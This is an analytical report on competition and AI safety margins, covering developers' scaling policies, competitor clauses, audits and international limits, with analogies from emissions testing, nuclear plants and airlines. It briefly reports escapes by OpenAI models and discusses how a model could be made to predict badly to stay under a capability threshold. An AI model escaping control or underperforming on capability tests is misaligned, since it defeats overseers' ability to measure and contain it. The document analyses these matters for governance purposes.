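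*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a similar problem, in which developers agree to slow down but can see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a developer can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes related work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race indefinitely only if the risk of disaster is low. This matches the payoff example, where the developers cut only if L is small enough.

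*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants raced an opponent and could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A developer with a comfortable lead may therefore still face a rival that cuts safety to catch up. However, the experiment tested individuals in a simple game, not companies with boards, lawyers and regulators.

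### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections provide some of the clearest evidence that competition can erode a safety rule. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions at a fixed price, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. The study counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood.

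| Tests | Change in pass rate for each additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All facilities, before adjustments | +0.07 |
| All facilities, after adjustments | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |

The average pass rate was 93%, so an increase of 0.07 points means one more rival led a facility to pass about one in 100 cars that should have failed.

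The details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year. A mechanic can clear a car's stored fault codes before the test, and the effect of competition was strongest for cars built before 2001, for which the rules made this easier. Facilities that tested only their own fleets had no customers to lose, and they were not more lenient when more testing facilities were nearby. Competition also had no effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

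New facilities responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. The new facilities had few loyal customers, and 40% of them closed within a year.

Each rival's effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies of an older test that was easier to manipulate estimated that garages passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Most of that cheating probably doesn't depend on having another garage within two blocks, although a garage with no close neighbor can still lose customers to one a mile away.

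Competition also seems to encourage cheating among carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of emissions from real cars, which found more cheating where buyers had a wider choice of similar models.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

American nuclear plants are the best-known case in which competition did not shrink safety margins. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. The rest stayed under price regulation, which let their owners recover their costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at the two groups of plants, which removes any trend they shared.

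The plants that were sold had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. Hausman suggests the reason is that outages are expensive. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour loses $480,000 a day when it is shut down. An owner that can recover its costs through regulated prices loses less from a shutdown.

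The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse.

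The evidence doesn't cover the worst accidents, which are too rare to count. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

The payoff example helps explain why reactors and garages responded differently. A garage loses nothing when a car it passed pollutes the air, and its customer wants the car to pass, so L is close to zero. A reactor's owner loses money whenever a malfunction leads to a shutdown. But because of limited liability, the owner would not pay for all the damage from a major accident, so L is too low for the accidents that matter most.

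### Airlines and their profits

Airlines have a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes, but financial pressure may still affect how much they spend on safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared each year's accidents at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with the airline's operating margin the year before. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

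In the basic analysis, this relationship fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so the explanation probably isn't just that well-run airlines are both safer and more profitable. The relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample and unclear among the largest. Rose suggests the largest airlines may have had easier access to money or closer supervision from the FAA.

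Low profits are not the same as competition, and US airlines as a whole did not become more dangerous after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after it. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Safety had been improving for decades, so deregulation may not have caused these declines, but the long-term trend did not clearly slow.

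Engine maintenance shows how a company can cut spending without cutting safety. After deregulation, airlines waited longer between visits to the repair shop, but their engines were no more likely to shut down. At least by that measure, the earlier schedule was more cautious than necessary.

From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about one in 870,000 flights on new jet airlines, compared with one in 11.8 million on established ones. The first figure is based on only three fatal accidents, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the higher risk on new airlines fits the evidence from New York, where new garages were the most willing to cheat when they had competitors.

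*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978 and that less profitable airlines had more of them. According to Brigham Young University, Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction. Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less profitable airlines are less safe, but the studies compare different things, because an airline can have low profits and still be close to its own target.

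Madsen doesn't think managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. People don't always realize they are taking risks to achieve a goal, so such cuts would be hard to find in a company's records.

### Drift toward the limit

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how an organization can lose its safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. Managers push for efficiency, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Under these pressures, people tend to keep the small changes that save money or effort, and the organization gradually moves toward the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns push in the other direction.

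One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers made the ship less stable. The design of the berth, pressure to save time and the crew's working patterns also made the docking procedure less safe. Different people made these decisions, and each could see only part of the effect.

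Suppose a ferry company starts with a margin of 4σ against Gaussian errors, so about one trip in 32,000 ends in an accident. Five departments each make a change that reduces the margin by 0.4σ.

| Changes made | Remaining margin | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0σ | 1 in 32,000 trips |
| One | 3.6σ | 1 in 6,300 |
| Three | 2.8σ | 1 in 390 |
| Five | 2.0σ | 1 in 44 |

After the first change, a ferry that sails once a day has a 94% chance of completing a year without an accident, so the department that made the change could easily conclude it was safe. Each later change of the same size adds much more risk than the one before, but the department making it may not know how much margin other departments have already used.

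The developers in the payoff example cut their safety margins deliberately, after comparing the gain with the risk. Larger fines or greater liability can change that decision, but they do less to stop drift, because the people who use up the margin don't think they are taking a risk. Those people need to know how much margin is left, and someone has to add up the changes made in different departments. Drift can also happen without a rival cutting first.

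Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from investigations of major accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators rarely study organizations that came close to the limit and then recovered, so these cases don't show how often drift ends in disaster. Chernobyl was also a Soviet state plant with no commercial rivals, so pressure to meet a production target may be enough to cause drift without the competitive pressure Rasmussen blames. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the explanation is consistent but not how common the problem is in real organizations.

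## What AI developers have done under competition, and ways to hold the margin

An AI developer can lose its safety margin through one open decision or, as Rasmussen described, through small changes that each look reasonable. Five kinds of change would count as erosion: moving a limit, narrowing what a rule covers, accepting weaker evidence that a model is safe, cutting back on testing, and removing a safeguard. Some of these changes affect only the written rule at first, because it covers models nobody has built yet.

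Anthropic has weakened its promises about future models, and OpenAI has given itself written permission to lower its requirements if a rival is careless. There is much less evidence that either company has removed protections from existing models, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most important work so that it could fix safety problems.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's record is the easiest to check because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the policy's revisions since 2023. At first sight, four of them seem to weaken the policy.

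| Date | Change | Kind of erosion | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests come after six months of improvements to a model, not three | Less frequent testing | Teams were testing often instead of thoroughly |
| May 2025 | The standard for preventing theft of models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Narrower scope | The main danger came from users, and few employees could steal a model |
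| February 2026 | The pledge to pause disappears | Limit moved | Rivals might carry on without similar protections |
| July 2026 | Fast progress doesn't cross the threshold for automated research if the pace is constant or slowing | Limit moved | Such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating |

The 2024 change may have improved testing, if teams used the extra time well. The timing of the May 2025 change is more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month the standard first took effect.

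Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite went furthest in dropping commitments. GovAI notes that Anthropic stopped promising security strong enough to keep governments from stealing its models, and now lists it only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to write a detailed safety argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation.

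Anthropic's pledge to pause allowed for exceptions from the start. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Still, breaking the pledge would have been embarrassing, and keeping it would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which a company admits to high risk but defends a release is unlikely to have the same effect.

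GovAI also found that the rewrite lowered none of the protections Anthropic already had in place. For future protections, Anthropic previously started from strong ones that it could lower if rivals did without them. It now starts from weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic has met some of the goals that replaced its old promises. One was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

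### Whether competition was the reason

Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because of competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected, before the pledge had put it at a disadvantage.

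Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the protections that later levels might require were more than any one company could provide alone. RAND, a research organization, describes its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

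Without rivals, Anthropic might still have changed its tests and stopped specifying protections years in advance, but it could have kept its promise to wait until the protections existed, however long that took. The political climate also mattered mainly because Anthropic wanted governments to bind other companies. So competition probably explains why Anthropic dropped the promise, but not most of the changes to its tests. Ordinary commercial pressure may also have contributed, since even a monopolist loses revenue while it waits.

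The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome protections or a pause. GovAI thinks openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and arguing, whenever it became inconvenient, that a release added little risk. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research fits this argument, since the announcement no longer committed it to a pause. But this is only one case, and METR had already raised the question publicly.

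In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement is good evidence of how the pressure feels to employees, but it doesn't identify any safeguard that a company gave up because of it.

### OpenAI's clause and its pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had widened a similar exception in its own policy six months before OpenAI's update.

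Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 50%. If malicious users can turn to the rival's model anyway, OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 60% adds little risk. The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable or has many more users. The clause therefore lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's margin, though the duty to announce a change makes it harder to use quietly. The clause shows what OpenAI would permit itself to do, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards.

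OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the company wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also putting off its stock market listing for the year while it worked on safety.

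OpenAI would not have stopped if it had expected every lost week to be fatal. But most of the stoppages followed an attack or an escape by its own models, when continuing would have been hard to defend. They show that the company will accept a loss after a visible failure, and are weaker evidence that it would do so because of a warning alone, although the policy that made Astra's cyber skills a reason to stop was in place before the summer.

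Competition can also improve safety practices. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks hiring is part of the reason. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei is praising his own strategy, but his account is plausible where talented researchers are scarce and care about safety. Hiring pressure works less well for safeguards that outsiders can't see.

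### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three scenarios that depend on competitors. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so with a five-month lead it would cover less than five months of delay. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong's race model gives up caution when a rival gets close.

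The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does.

The third applies when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, and it doesn't require a highly capable model. Anthropic promises only a "significant effort" to match the safeguard, and says it won't necessarily delay anything.

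| When Anthropic has a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors that have or will soon have one can show that they are safe | To delay until its protections are at least as good |
| At least one of those competitors can't show this | No delay |
| Anthropic can't tell which case applies | To use its best judgment |

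So the policy contains no promise to delay in the case that worries people most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to whoever is running the company at the time.

The demand for evidence about every competitor is also hard to meet. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Even if all four could, Anthropic would need to know that they could, and companies keep their models and security arrangements secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information.

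### Whether the November announcement triggers a delay

Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold. On the public evidence, the announcement doesn't trigger a delay under any of these promises.

A developer can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal pace, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The policy's example of a normal year is a ninefold improvement in effective scale, a measure that combines more computing with better algorithms, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

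Anthropic relied on expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a particular model and the later one concerns the company's rate of progress.

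The promises to delay depend on models, so the announcement might not trigger them. But the first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", and Anthropic may be close to having one, since it expects its future models to bring such rapid progress. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or when they will arrive.

Even on that reading, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close, and its own statements suggest otherwise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research, and that it will not slow the frontier on its own. OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we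 want*. As for the second scenario, Anthropic has not announced strong evidence that all its close competitors can show they are safe.

Meeting the threshold does trigger other plans. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans regular alignment assessments and ambitious research on security. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

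The old policy would have been more demanding. GovAI explains that the new threshold closely resembles the higher of the two thresholds Anthropic previously used for AI research. If Anthropic had reached that threshold under the old policy without the required protections, it would have had to pause or invoke the exception that applied if rivals were careless. Anthropic had left most of those protections undefined, so it would first have had to decide what they were.

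### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional promise can still be useful because it reassures a cautious developer that others won't take advantage of its caution. Whether it works depends on whether the developers already have their margins in place. In the earlier example, two developers each get 50 if both keep their margins and 30 if both cut them. Suppose each promises to keep its margin as long as the other does. If both start with their margins and can see each other's cuts, neither has a reason to cut first. But if both start without margins, each can wait forever for the other to add one without breaking its promise.

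OpenAI's clause allows it to relax strong safeguards, while Anthropic's revised policy starts with weaker safeguards and allows it to strengthen them, which depends on some developer doing so first. Developers could avoid this problem with an agreement modeled on treaties that take effect once enough countries have joined. Each developer would promise to adopt the same safeguard on a fixed date, provided that a named list of competitors had signed too. Any refusal to sign would be public.

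### Audits and standards

Someone needs to check promises like these. In the earlier example, a secret cut is worthwhile only if it stays hidden more than two thirds of the time, so even imperfect inspection can change the decision.

The voluntary White House accord of September 29 moves in this direction. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that falls behind can stop cooperating and lose little except its reputation.

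An auditor also needs something definite to check. In its policy, Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" that risk is contained, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Even a numerical threshold can be vague in practice. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speedup in AI progress, just short of the required 2, but the error in any such estimate is probably far larger than the 0.03 difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15, though METR thought it might have.

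An industry standards body could settle the method in advance and decide how to handle close cases. For example, if estimates of the speedup are usually accurate to within 0.3, developers could treat 1.7 as the threshold. This is constraint tightening again, and it would remove much of the reason to argue over differences of a few hundredths. The body could also publish examples of safety arguments it had accepted and rejected, so that "strong" meant roughly the same thing at each company. It would still need a way to stop members from leaving when a standard became inconvenient. Governments or insurers could help by dealing only with members.

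### Legal minimums and who gains from them

Companies can't opt out of a legal minimum. Support for one also follows from Anthropic's own argument, because a company that can't slow down unless its competitors do should want a law that makes them slow down. GovAI thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote such laws than its reasoning implied.

In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei went further and called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. OpenAI has asked governments to set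 shared standards for when and how development should slow or stop.

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, and The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation in its subtitle. The concern is reasonable because some compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they take 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion. Established developers may therefore welcome a rule that keeps newcomers out.

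The company's motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good, though. A legislator can exempt small developers, as the state laws do and as Anthropic's policy recommends, or fund audits with a fee that rises with revenue. The more serious difficulty is that a small developer can still build a dangerous model. An exemption based on a model's abilities would handle this better than one based on revenue, but it would bring back the problem of vague tests.

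### Agreements between developers

Developers could agree on common limits without waiting for a law, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. An agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction, even if its purpose were safety. An exemption would remove the legal risk but make it easier for companies to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety agreement. Congress could limit this danger by restricting the exemption to specified safety measures, requiring a regulator to approve each agreement, and excluding any discussion of prices.

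ABC News reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is clearly true of measures a company adopts by itself. Sharing information about security flaws is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. A joint limit on the pace of development most needs legal protection.

Such a limit is central to the plan Amodei published in September, which has three parts. First, companies would host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do without waiting for its rivals. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second and third parts depend on competitors and governments. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

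By Anthropic's definition of fast progress, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement and a year at double pace brings an 81-fold improvement. A speed limit of one and a half times the normal pace would allow a 27-fold improvement, because 9^1.5 = 27. After a year, a developer that kept to the limit would be a factor of three behind one moving at double pace, which is three months of the faster developer's progress. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. That is persuasive if everyone slows down together, but for a developer acting alone, three months a year is a serious loss. The project in Kokotajlo's imagined scenario lost its race by about that much.

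### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI's proposal of November 30 would limit what models can do instead of how fast they improve. *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules so that they aren't left behind.

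OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the geometric average of their inverses, so probabilities of one in two and one in eight give √(2 × 8), or 4.

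A single number would leave less room for dispute than the phrase "a strong argument", and a developer can calculate it early in training. But it measures only part of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers would also have to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data, and agree on units, because different models divide text into different pieces.

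A limit on perplexity also reverses companies' usual incentive to score well on tests. A company that wanted to stay below a capability threshold would benefit from making its model predict badly during the test. An inspector would therefore need access to the model itself rather than a figure from the developer.

OpenAI has suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it has not proposed a value. It also hasn't said who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for international coordination in September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), so the company has been moving toward shared limits for some time. But the proposal doesn't restrict anyone until other developers accept a specific threshold and someone to check compliance.

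### Agreements between countries

If a limit applies only to American companies, the same problem remains between countries. In the earlier example, a rule that bound only one developer left it with 20 and its rival with 60.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which he compares to treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter the other.

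Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but an AI training run looks much like any other work in a data center. A limit on the speed of AI development would need inspectors inside the data centers or reliable records of how each country used its chips. A ban on specific uses is easier to agree to because neither side gives up much by keeping it, but for the same reason it would do little to slow a race.

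A country that is ahead can slow down without waiting for complete agreement. Suppose American developers have a six-month lead and slow to 80% of a foreign rival's pace. They lose about six days of their lead each month, so it lasts two and a half years. It would last longer if the rival depended partly on copying American models, since slower American progress would also slow the rival. This is the strongest case for combining a modest slowdown with export controls, though it works only if the lead is real and developers use the time for safety work.

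Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to cover in an agreement. A developer can't recall one after releasing it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. At a discussion described by IT Brief UK, speakers warned that restricting individual models would not be enough if other developers released systems with fewer controls or if open models made dangerous uses harder to contain. Any agreement would therefore have to apply before a developer published the weights. Even then, governments would have to prepare for models the agreement failed to stop, such as by repairing vulnerable software and monitoring for new diseases.
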